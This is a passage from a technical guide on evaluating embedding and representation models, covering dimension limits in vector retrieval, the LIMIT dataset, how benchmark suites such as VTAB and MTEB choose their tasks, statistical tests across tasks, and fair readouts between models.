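| Positions of facial features (CelebA) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Body pose in sport (Leeds Sports Pose) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The appearance network does no better than a network with random weights on flowers, and the spatial network does slightly worse than random weights on 300W. Both networks are useful on other tasks, so each failed to keep one kind of information rather than being poorly trained in general. The body pose results are weaker evidence, because the gap of 0.01 between the two networks is smaller than the variation between test splits.

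The default network beats both specialists on all three recognition tasks, which suggests that recognition benefits from partly ignoring both position and colour. Developers chose this mix of alterations largely because it works well on recognition benchmarks such as ImageNet. But with this mix, the default network scores 21 points of R² lower on 300W than the appearance network. Training on labels can have a similar effect. A supervised ResNet-50 in the same study scores 0.86 on flowers but 0.17 on 300W, presumably because ImageNet's labels do not depend on where anything is in the picture.

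If each model lacks something that the other has, one remedy is to join their vectors end to end. The span of the joined vector contains both original spans, so by the algebra above its training error is never higher than that of either model alone, but it can do worse on new examples. The joined spatial and appearance vectors score 0.68 on flowers, below the spatial network alone, and 0.62 on 300W, below the appearance network alone. On each task, they still score far higher than the other network does alone. Joining all three networks gives the best average over the six tasks, 0.71 compared with 0.67 for the default network. Some of that gain comes from using more networks, since three separately trained default networks average 0.69 when joined.

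It is easy to explain a model's poor result after the fact by saying that its vectors lost the relevant information, so such explanations need checking. Ericsson and colleagues noticed that the supervised network's vector for a photograph of an aircraft depended mainly on the sky, while the self-supervised networks' vectors depended on the aircraft itself. They used this to explain why the supervised model recognises aircraft types with 43.59% accuracy through a linear probe, compared with 54.49% for DeepCluster-v2. Yet with few-shot prototypes, which use the same frozen vectors, the supervised model has the best aircraft score of all 14 models, at 68.90%. Its vectors must therefore contain substantial information about aircraft, and part of the reversal must come from the readout.

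### How many sets of documents a vector can return

In retrieval, the document vectors are fixed in advance and each query supplies one new vector. To return exactly the right k documents, the query vector has to point in a direction that ranks those k ahead of all the others. A collection of n documents contains C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) different sets of k documents, and in a space with few dimensions, query vectors can rank only a limited number of those sets first.

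Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, put a number on this. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, that some query can return each possible set of k, and that every relevant document scores at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. The margin γ allows for noise and rounding. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

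The proof is a packing argument. If two queries return different sets, the first ranks some document i above some document j by at least 2γ, and the second ranks j above i by at least 2γ. Two document vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d such balls can fit.

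For a million documents and a γ of 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Current models commonly produce vectors with 768 to 4,096 dimensions, so the bound doesn't matter for queries with a few relevant documents, but it is a constraint for queries with a thousand if users need every possible set.

The bound gives only the minimum number of dimensions. To see how many are enough in practice, Weller and colleagues adjusted the query and document vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. With 46 documents this took 12 dimensions, although the bound requires only three. By fitting a curve to such results, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about four million documents.

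That estimate looks too pessimistic as a statement about geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a near-optimal margin, so the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. They also repeated the experiment with freely adjustable vectors and found that training with the sigmoid loss, instead of the objective Weller and colleagues had used, succeeded in far fewer dimensions. If no margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, or five dimensions for pairs. But the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents may then be so close that a small rounding error changes the results.

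### LIMIT, where keyword search beats strong embedding models

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from this idea. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct answers. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

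The questions are very easy for a system that can read the documents. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given the 46 relevant documents and all the queries at once. The table below shows six embedding models' results on LIMIT and their average scores on BEIR, a widely used suite of search tasks. Recall@100 is the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results.

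| Model | Dimensions | BEIR average | LIMIT recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 62.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 62.7 | 10.0 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 57.4 | 12.9 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 57.1 | 8.3 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 56.4 | 18.9 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 55.2 | 3.3 |

BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s that scores documents by the words they share with the query, reaches 93.6 on LIMIT. The six embedding models form 15 pairs, and in 8 of them the model that scores higher on BEIR scores lower on LIMIT, about as many as chance would give. Qwen3 Embedding, for example, ranks first of the six on BEIR and fifth on LIMIT.

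BM25's lead depends on matching words. Weller and colleagues made a second version of the 46-document collection, replacing the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, which left BM25 behind most of the embedding models.

### Too few dimensions, or queries in the wrong place

Dimension is a poor explanation for the scores on LIMIT, which Weller and colleagues present as a demonstration of the dimension limit. Four models with the same 4,096 dimensions range from 4.8 to 18.9, and the 46 relevant documents need only 12 dimensions when the vectors can be set freely. Each model tested did improve as the researchers kept more of the numbers in its vectors (Promptriever's score rose from 0.1 with 32 numbers to 18.9 with all 4,096), but cutting a vector short harms any model that was not trained for it.

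Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, tested this directly. They took the document vectors from two models, DistilBERT with 768 dimensions and Qwen3-Embedding-4B with 2,560, and left them unchanged. For each LIMIT query, they then searched for the query vector that would best separate the right documents from the rest. They measured recall within the first two results, where a perfect system scores 1:

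| Query vectors | DistilBERT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best vectors found by direct search | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The model's own | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| The model's own after fine-tuning, new queries | 0.045 | 0.068 |

Some query vectors would retrieve the right documents perfectly from the existing document vectors, but the models don't produce them. Fine-tuning hardly helps these models. Qwen3 learned all 700 training queries perfectly, and those queries covered every relevant document, yet it still failed on the other 300. GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores one vector per token and compares query words with document words individually, scored 0.998 on the same 300 queries after fine-tuning.

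The perfect scores in the first row need some caution, because the direct search used the right answers. Like the training error of a linear probe, they measure what the vectors could fit, and high scores are unsurprising with hundreds of adjustable numbers and only two documents to place first. They rule out dimension as the obstacle on LIMIT, but they don't show that any practical training method would reach the same scores. Wikum and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning settings may account for part of the gap.

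The same gap appears in more realistic collections. Of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, 17 had a ceiling above 0.95 for both models. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3's own queries exceeded 0.5 on only two. The lowest ceiling was on TREC-COVID, a collection of research articles where a query has almost 500 relevant documents on average. Direct search reached 0.49 there with DistilBERT's vectors and 0.74 with Qwen3's. The theory predicts that dimension will matter on this kind of task, but the two models differ in much besides the length of their vectors.

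Using a single vector per document is impractical for some patterns of relevance. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of collections in which single vectors would have to grow exponentially to rank every relevant document above all the irrelevant ones, while models with several vectors per document need only polynomial growth. The 2k + 1 result implies that the number of dimensions can become that large only when queries have very many relevant documents.

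LIMIT is an extreme case. Weller and colleagues measured how much each query's relevant documents overlap with those of all the other queries. The average was 28.5 for LIMIT and below 0.6 for each of four ordinary search datasets. A poor LIMIT score is therefore weak evidence against a model for general search. But if users will look up single facts in long lists, such as one skill among dozens on a CV, a poor score is a good reason to also test keyword search or a multi-vector model.

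## Choosing the tasks, and how many

Whether a dataset like LIMIT belongs in a comparison depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who will only group news stories by topic can leave it out. This choice, made before any scoring, can determine which model scores highest.

### One use, a family of uses, or any use

When a model will be used for one known task, the best way to compare candidates is to test them on it. A company that wants to sort support tickets can label several hundred of its own, embed them with each candidate model and compare the classification accuracies. Public benchmarks use other text, such as film reviews or news articles, so their scores only suggest how the models will do on tickets, and they are least reliable for comparing strong models of different origins. Public scores are still useful for cutting a long list down to a few candidates.

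The test should match the job in details such as language, text length and the number of labelled examples available to the readout. The main reason to test more than one use is that uses change. Switching models means recomputing every stored vector, so a company that expects to add search or clustering later has a reason to test those too.

Models should be tested on a sample of tasks from the family of uses they are intended for, because results from a related family can mislead. On 74 tasks in European languages, Enevoldsen and colleagues report an average of 63.0 for GritLM-7B and 62.2 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. On 23 tasks in Indic languages, the smaller model averages 70.2 and GritLM-7B only 60.2. If a developer used the European results to choose a model for a service in India, they would pick the one that scores ten points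 lower on Indic tasks.

If some uses matter more than others, an evaluator can weight the tasks accordingly. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) reanalysed the scores of 16 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB. Rotation, a network trained to predict how far a picture had been turned, ranked sixth on the plain average but first when tasks about the layout of a scene got most of the weight. Few users can defend exact weights such as 0.7 and 0.15, so Longjohn and colleagues plotted the winner for every possible weighting of VTAB's three task groups. Users can then check whether the best model changes within the range of weights they consider reasonable.

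The claim that a model is general-purpose is the hardest to support, because it covers tasks that nobody has listed. Supporting it requires stating which tasks count and then choosing a representative sample of them.

### VTAB's answer: tasks as draws from a distribution

Zhai and colleagues made such a statement when they designed VTAB. They imagine a distribution P of possible tasks and define a model's score as its expected performance on a task drawn from P:

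score(A) = E[performance of A on task T after n labelled examples], with T drawn from P

The main version of VTAB uses 1,000 labelled training examples per task (n = 1,000). VTAB informally describes P, the distribution the tasks are drawn from, as "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone." This excludes tasks such as sorting pictures of objects by the spelling of their names, because the pictures don't show how the names are spelled.

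To check that their tasks fit this description, they gave human raters 20 example pictures per class from six of the tasks, without explaining what the classes meant. The raters counted objects with 99.0% accuracy (guessing would give 12.5%) and recognised cat and dog breeds with 63.1% accuracy (guessing would give 2.7%). Identifying cancerous tissue was harder, at 68.0% compared with 50% for guessing, but the raters beat chance on all six tasks.

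The 19 tasks form three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | Ordinary photographs of objects, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and house numbers |
| Specialized | 4 | Aerial and satellite images, tissue under a microscope, retinas |
| Structured | 8 | Mostly computer-generated scenes, where the model counts objects or judges distance, position or angle |

The structured group can reveal weaknesses that don't show up on photographs. With 1,000 labelled images and extensive tuning, a network trained from scratch reaches 48.0% accuracy on Pets, and pretraining it on ImageNet's labels raises that to 90.4%. On a task that involves predicting how high the camera was above a toy, the same pretraining lowers accuracy from 79.1% to 57.8%. In a suite with only the natural group, pretraining would have appeared to give a large and nearly uniform benefit.

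Nobody can draw at random from all tasks a human can solve, so Zhai and colleagues picked VTAB's 19 tasks by hand and kept them fixed. They acknowledge the risk of what they call meta-overfitting: if developers keep whatever works on these 19 tasks, scores on them can rise faster than performance on other tasks. To reduce this risk, they forbid pretraining on any VTAB task, even on its unlabelled images. They also found that VTAB rankings were more likely to hold on new tasks than rankings from the Visual Decathlon, an older suite in which nine of the ten tasks use natural images. That supports the decision to go beyond natural images, although it doesn't show that these 19 tasks represent P well.

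### Why more tasks help more than more instances

If tasks are draws from a distribution, an average over a few of them is an estimate, and its likely error follows from a short formula. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation, or spread, of σ_task. Within a task, the difference varies from instance to instance with a spread of σ_inst. For T independent tasks with n instances each,

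standard error = √(σ_task²/T + σ_inst²/(T n))

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average difference and the true one. Suppose the task spread is 5 points and the instance spread is 50. Two classifiers have an instance spread of 50 when exactly one of them is right on a quarter of the instances, because the difference is then 100 or −100 points on that quarter and zero on the rest.

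| Tasks | Instances per task | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

Making one task a hundred times larger hardly reduces the error, because extra instances reduce only the second term. Spreading the original 1,000 labels over twenty tasks cuts the error by almost two thirds.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are enough. With the same spreads and 1,000 instances per task, reducing the standard error to half the true gap takes 5 tasks for a gap of five points, 28 for two points and 110 for one point. Even then, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about half the time. Leaderboards with a few dozen tasks therefore cannot support general claims about differences of a few tenths of a point, unless the two models differ by nearly the same amount on every task.

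If the models will be used for a single known task, only the difference on that target task matters, so the first term disappears and the standard error is 50/√n. About 95 labelled examples from the target task give an error of 5.1 points. Twenty public tasks of 1,000 instances each predict the difference no better, because the target task will deviate from their average by about 5 points. This assumes that the target task is a typical draw from the same distribution as the public tasks. If it is unusual, the public tasks are even less informative.

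### Eleven datasets, two models

Real scores behave much like the example. The table below shows DeepCluster-v2's linear-probe accuracy minus the supervised network's on the 11 many-shot datasets of Ericsson and colleagues. The last column ranks the differences by absolute value.

| Dataset | DeepCluster-v2's lead, in points | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 13.68 | 11 |
| Aircraft | 10.90 | 10 |
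| Food | 8.45 | 9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 6.39 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.71 | 7 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 4.99 | 6 |
| Flowers | 4.79 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.60 | 4 |
| Caltech-101 | 1.15 | 2 |
| VOC2007 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Pets | −2.09 | 3 |

DeepCluster-v2 leads by 5.2 points on average. The standard deviation of its lead across the 11 datasets is 4.7 points, which already includes the noise from having a limited number of instances. The standard error is therefore 4.7/√11, or 1.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from 2.0 to 8.3 points. If the datasets were a random sample of tasks, DeepCluster-v2 would clearly be the better model on average.

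The corresponding interval for one more task of the same kind runs from −5.7 to 16.0 points. It is this wide because a single task can lie far from the average. On Pets, for example, the model with the better average loses. More datasets would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

The standard error of 1.4 is also too small, because the 11 datasets are not independent draws. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small images of everyday objects, Cars and Aircraft both test recognition of a vehicle's exact model, and all 11 involve identifying what a photograph shows. A model with an advantage on such photographs therefore scores higher on many of the datasets. Longjohn and colleagues point out that when scores on different tasks are positively correlated, a calculation that assumes independence gives only a lower bound on the variance.

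If the differences on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the first term of the formula becomes σ_task²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. With a modest ρ of 0.2, the standard error for twenty tasks of 1,000 instances rises from 1.2 to 2.5, and adding more such tasks cannot bring it below 2.2. For the 11 real datasets, the same correlation would make the standard error about 2.7 instead of 1.4, partly because related tasks make the observed spread too small. DeepCluster-v2's lead would then be less than two standard errors.

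Hand-picking tasks adds an error that no formula measures. Researchers choose datasets that are free, well known and easy to run, and developers may have tuned their models on the same ones. The interval from 2.0 to 8.3 therefore applies at best to popular photo datasets, and not to X-rays or to finding objects in a scene.

### Significance tests across tasks

The number of tasks is also the sample size for a significance test of a general claim. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) stresses that the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many instances each contains. He advises against the usual paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. The test treats a one-point difference as equivalent on every dataset, requires the differences to be roughly normally distributed when there are fewer than about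 30 datasets, and can lose power because of a single outlier.

For two models he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks in the table above. The ranks of the datasets that DeepCluster-v2 wins add up to 63, and Pets, the only one it loses, has rank 3. If neither model tended to do better, every combination of signs would be equally likely, and only 10 of the 2,048 combinations are at least this lopsided in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.005. Like the standard error, the test assumes independent datasets, so the p-value is also too small here.

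For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the researcher still has to find out which models differ. Ten models make 45 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if all ten were equally good. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) says researchers must correct for the number of comparisons, whichever test they use for the pairs. The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. García and Herrera (2008) cover more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*.

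Longjohn and colleagues address the narrower question of how much the result depends on the particular test images. They keep VTAB's 19 tasks fixed and bootstrap the images, which means drawing a new test set of the same size from each task's images, with replacement, and recomputing the average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. They had only published accuracies to work from, so they simulated individual answers that matched those accuracies.

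Two of their models show how much the two questions can differ. Sup-100% learned from ImageNet's labels alone, and Sup-Exemplar-100% also learned to recognise altered copies of the same picture. With the tasks fixed, Sup-Exemplar-100% leads by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.7, so its lead on these 19 tasks is secure. Zhai and colleagues also published task-by-task scores for the two methods after more extensive tuning. In those scores the average lead is 1.4 points, but its standard deviation across tasks is 4.5, which gives a standard error of 1.0. Sup-Exemplar-100% wins ten tasks and loses nine, and the Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference. Nearly two thirds of its total lead comes from one task, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where it scores 96.4% against 78.8% for Sup-100%.

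Both analyses are correct. Someone who cares only about these 19 tasks can confidently choose Sup-Exemplar-100%, but the results give little evidence about which model is better for other visual tasks.

Longjohn and colleagues also offer a Bayesian method, which adds prior knowledge about how well each model performs. In their demonstration, two models answer questions in three tasks, and the better one is ahead only on a task with 200 questions. The Bayesian method detects this difference, which the bootstrap misses. But the prior they chose favoured the better model by 2.5 points and carried as much weight as 4,000 questions per task, so most of the evidence came from the prior. The method can help when some tasks are very small, provided the prior comes from real earlier results.

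### Removing tasks that repeat each other

Related tasks provide overlapping information, so a suite can often drop many of them without much change in its ranking of models. If two columns of the score matrix correlate strongly across models, the two tasks give nearly the same ranking, so a researcher can group such tasks and keep one or a few from each group.

The content of the tasks is a less reliable guide, because different models can do well on two tasks that use the same pictures. Two VTAB tasks, counting objects and estimating the distance to the nearest one, use the same computer-generated pictures. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that scores on the distance task correlate negatively with the average VTAB score.

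Xiao and colleagues used groups of this kind to choose MIEB-lite, a set of 51 of MIEB's 130 tasks. Voyage-multimodal-3 ranks first on both versions. E5-V is second on the full suite and siglip-so400m-patch14-384, a CLIP-style model, is third, but the CLIP-style model takes second place on MIEB-lite. A smaller suite can therefore keep the general order of models and still change which of two close candidates ranks higher.

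Enevoldsen and colleagues used prediction instead of pairwise correlation to shorten MMTEB. For each task, they left out one model, fitted a linear regression that predicts the task's scores from scores on the other tasks, and used it to predict the missing model's score. After doing this for every model, they compared the predicted ranking with the real one. They removed the task whose ranking was easiest to predict and repeated the process with the remaining tasks. For the multilingual suite, they stopped when the best remaining prediction had a Spearman correlation below 0.8.

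A task stayed in the suite if it was the only one of its type in some language, or if its predicted scores were too far from the real ones, even when their order was right. The removals cut the multilingual suite from 343 tasks to 131, and a review by speakers of the languages brought it to 132. The English suite went from 56 tasks to 41.

They also made the individual tasks smaller. For retrieval, they kept at most 1,000 queries per dataset and, for each query, the 250 documents that three existing search systems ranked highest. This cut collections of more than five million documents to at most 250,000 and did not change the order of the models they checked. By the variance formula, smaller tasks lose little precision. With twenty tasks and the spreads used above, going from 100,000 instances per task to 1,000 raises the standard error only from 1.12 to 1.17. However, if a new model wrongly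 favours documents that all three older systems ranked low, the test will miss the mistake because those documents have been removed.

Shrinking the English tasks without removing any gave a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the original, and removing tasks as well lowered it to 0.90. Some of that drop was intentional, because Enevoldsen and colleagues also left out two datasets that many developers train on, and small English models trained on them fell in the ranking. A model with seven billion parameters finishes the new English suite in about three hours on one processor, whereas the old suite could take two days, though on an older processor.

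The reduction preserved the order of the models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested. Their main results cover 12 models, far fewer than the number of tasks, so the estimates of which tasks are predictable rest on little data. Tasks that rank today's models alike may also rank a future model differently if it is trained in a new way. Zhai and colleagues give the same warning about short versions of VTAB. When they searched for the sets of five tasks that best reproduced the full ranking, the top sets usually covered several domains but differed from one another. A short suite is therefore good for quick screening, but the final comparison should include the tasks it left out.

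### When the tasks do not exist

For many languages the problem is the opposite, and there are too few tasks to remove any. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, counted the datasets on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard for 12 Slavic languages and eight task types. They called two datasets redundant when the models' scores on them had a correlation above 0.9. Their tables cover 96 combinations of language and task type:

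| Datasets available | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| One | 35 |
| Several, but all redundant | 6 |
| At least two that are not redundant | 17 |

Only 17 combinations of language and task type, fewer than one in five, have the two different datasets needed to check whether a ranking holds across datasets. Seven of those 17 are in bitext mining. Ten of the 12 languages have no dataset for semantic similarity. Ukrainian has datasets for only three of the eight task types, and none for classification.

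Consistent results across languages can be weak evidence when most languages have few datasets. For example, llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranks first in clustering for all 12 languages, but nine of them have only one clustering dataset. In bitext mining, multilingual-e5-large-instruct leads in the five languages whose three datasets are redundant, while LaBSE-en-ru leads in six of the seven languages with more varied datasets. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues attribute this split mainly to the datasets rather than the languages, but a reader who saw only the winners might conclude that Slovak and Czech need different models.

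The count covers one leaderboard in December 2025, and separate benchmarks exist for some languages, including Polish. Broader coverage doesn't make most models reliable either. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) drew different selections of datasets from correlated groups on the same leaderboard. Across five languages and nine task types, llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model to stay competitive in every language. Most models did well only on some task types or with some selections of datasets. Someone who needs a Ukrainian classifier will have to label some Ukrainian text, since no score on this leaderboard measures that use directly.

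### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Dehghani and colleagues use the term "task selection bias" for the influence of the selected tasks on the outcome of a comparison. They measured it on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using the scores of more than 55 models. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. Many of these models were variants of the same basic design, so some of the changes in rank probably involve tiny gaps in score, though published rankings rarely separate tiny gaps from large ones either.

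They did the same for 32 image models on VTAB. The ranking by the structured group alone had a Kendall's tau of about 0.7 with the ranking by all 19 tasks, so about 15% of model pairs changed order. For single tasks, the average tau was about 0.60, which means 20% of pairs changed order, and some tasks had a negative tau. Each of these tasks also counts towards the full score, which makes the agreement look better than it would with a separate set of tasks.

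This bias can matter even when no one cheats. Dehghani and colleagues argue that reviewers ask for results on established benchmarks whether or not those benchmarks suit the method, so developers keep improving the kinds of models that the benchmarks favour. By their count, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE involve judging how two texts relate to each other. This favours networks that process both texts together, which is often too slow for a large search system. A high GLUE score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform when it has to embed each document separately.

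### Signs of a badly chosen suite

A published comparison deserves suspicion if its authors don't say what the tasks are meant to represent, or if they report only part of a standard suite without giving a reason. Choosing the tasks after seeing the scores is worse, because six models could each have ranked first depending on which four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks were used.

A lead that depends on one task is another warning, and anyone with the score matrix can check for it by leaving out each task in turn. Without the counting task, Sup-Exemplar-100%'s lead over Sup-100% drops from 1.4 points to 0.5. DeepCluster-v2 passes the same check, still leading the supervised network by 4.3 points without Cars.

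Some tasks, such as EuroSAT after fine-tuning, are too easy to show differences between the models. When Zhai and colleagues gave four networks all the available training images instead of 1,000, each scored 100.0% at locating a shape in a picture. Enevoldsen and colleagues screened for such cases by running two small models on every proposed task. They looked more closely at a task if a score was near perfect or within 2% of chance, or if the two models scored about the same. They kept some of these tasks, because a score near chance can also mean that a task is simply hard.

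Data errors matter most when models have similar scores. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study that found wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, including on 6% of the images in ImageNet's validation set. Correcting the labels changed the order of models with similar scores. Translation is another concern in multilingual suites. MMTEB excludes machine translations but accepts human ones, and some of its tasks reuse labels from English originals. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that this may favour models trained on English or translated text. A suite that covers many languages can therefore still measure mostly how well a model handles text translated from English.

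## Giving every model the same readout and the same preparation

A well-chosen set of tasks can still give a misleading comparison if the evaluator treats the models differently. The readout may suit one model better than another, or one developer may have trained on data similar to the test data. Either can change how the models rank on the same dataset.

### One dataset, three readouts

Ericsson and colleagues scored their 14 networks on Cars with a linear probe, with few-shot prototypes and after fine-tuning. The table gives six networks' percent accuracy, with their ranks among all 14 in brackets.

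| Model | Linear probe | Few-shot prototypes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 58.60 (1) | 69.50 (3) | 87.27 (1) |
| BYOL | 56.40 (2) | 71.01 (2) | 84.60 (4) |
| SwAV | 54.06 (3) | 67.83 (4) | 86.76 (2) |
| SimCLR-v2 | 50.37 (4) | 64.25 (5) | 79.84 (7) |
| Supervised | 44.92 (5) | 82.72 (1) | 82.61 (6) |
| SeLa-v2 | 36.86 (9) | 57.12 (9) | 85.62 (3) |

The supervised network trails DeepCluster-v2 by 13.7 points with a linear probe but leads it by 13.2 with prototypes. SeLa-v2, another self-supervised model that learns from groups of similar images, moves from ninth to third after fine-tuning. Switching from the linear probe to fine-tuning reverses the order of 16 of the 91 pairs of networks. Switching from ImageNet to Cars with a linear probe also reverses 16, so changing the readout altered this ranking as much as changing the dataset did.

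The prototype column is harder to compare with the others because the task changes along with the readout. Each draw contains only five car models, whereas the linear probe has to distinguish all 196 in the collection. Some of the supervised network's improvement may come from the easier task.

Fine-tuning also makes the score depend more on the training recipe. On VOC2007, which contains photographs of everyday objects, MoCo-v2 scores 82.69 with a linear probe but 71.71 after fine-tuning, and drops from sixth place to thirteenth. Fine-tuning could in principle match the linear probe by leaving the representation almost unchanged, so the lower score probably comes from overfitting or from training settings that didn't suit this network. DeepCluster-v2's score on the same dataset rises by a point after fine-tuning.

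### Which readout predicts results elsewhere

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, asked which readout on ImageNet best predicts how models will rank on other datasets. They scored 26 self-supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet, using five readouts on that dataset: nearest neighbours, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labelled images. They then ranked the same models on eleven other datasets using nearest neighbours, linear probes and full fine-tuning.

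Averaged over datasets and readouts, the linear probe was the best predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, followed by nearest neighbours at 0.84. The linear probe and nearest-neighbour rankings on ImageNet itself were almost identical (0.99). Full fine-tuning was a worse predictor. When the new datasets had different categories from ImageNet, nearest neighbours on ImageNet correlated at 0.96 with nearest neighbours on the new data, compared with 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

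Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's images predicted fine-tuning performance on other datasets better than fine-tuning on all of them did, and it took much less compute. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet.

The datasets all involve classification, so the correlations are weak evidence about detection or segmentation, where ImageNet rankings carried over poorly in the study by Ericsson and colleagues. Some of the datasets are also closely related, such as those that label wildlife photographs from one collection by family, genus and species. Predictions were less reliable when the new images showed ImageNet's categories in a different visual style.

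A readout can favour one network design over another. Some models need fine-tuning to show their quality while others do well with a linear probe, and Marks and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the network design. Researchers had believed it came from the training method, with fine-tuning needed for models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture and a linear probe sufficient for models trained to tell pictures apart. Two training methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, were available with both a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with both methods the transformer did better after fine-tuning than its linear-probe score would suggest. This evidence covers only two methods, but it is a reason to try both readouts when comparing the two designs.

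The scale of the vectors also matters. Suppose one number in a vector ranges over hundreds and is unrelated to the label, while another ranges from 0 to 1 and determines the label. The first number determines which neighbours count as close, so the useful one hardly affects the answer. Subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation removes the problem. Marks and colleagues found that this normalisation greatly improved the probe scores of SimSiam and MaskFeat but made no difference to DINO. Comparing DINO with MaskFeat on raw vectors would therefore partly measure a difference in scale that any user can easily remove.

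### A procedure for equal treatment

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Use the readout that the application will use. For search, rank documents by similarity. For a classifier on stored vectors, train a linear probe. If the team plans to fine-tune the model it picks, fine-tune every candidate.
2. Run each model as its developers intended, with the prefixes and other settings in its documentation.
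3. Give every model the same labelled examples, the same range of settings to search and the same number of attempts. Choose among the attempts on validation data, never on the test set.
4. Try the vectors with and without normalisation, and keep whichever works better for that model on the validation data.
5. Repeat the test with several random seeds, and report at least one other readout. If the order of the models changes, publish both orders.

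Treating models equally can require giving them different inputs. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how MTEB's maintainers stopped relying on developers' own scores and collected verified results. Some models need a prefix on queries and documents, others only on queries, and others a different instruction for each task type. One loads extra weights depending on the task. BGE models scored far below their published results until the maintainers added support for prefixes.

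A model can score higher than its rivals just because its developer tried more training settings for it. Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's score varies across training settings with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 random settings will on average score about 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of three about 0.8 points above it. A developer who tries 20 settings for a new model and three for its rival can therefore expect the new model to lead by about one point. Marks and colleagues avoided this by fixing typical settings from the literature for all 26 models. This treats the models equally, but it can still hurt a model that needs unusual settings, as may have happened to MoCo-v2 on VOC2007.

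### Training on the test task

Giving every model the same readout doesn't correct for differences in their earlier training. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice benchmark, even if it has never seen that benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

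Training on the test task covers any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer examples in the same format, or choosing the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. It differs from a leak, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data and the model may simply recall the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice, and it can benefit users whose own task resembles the benchmark. But it makes scores hard to compare, because developers do it to different degrees and seldom publish their training data.

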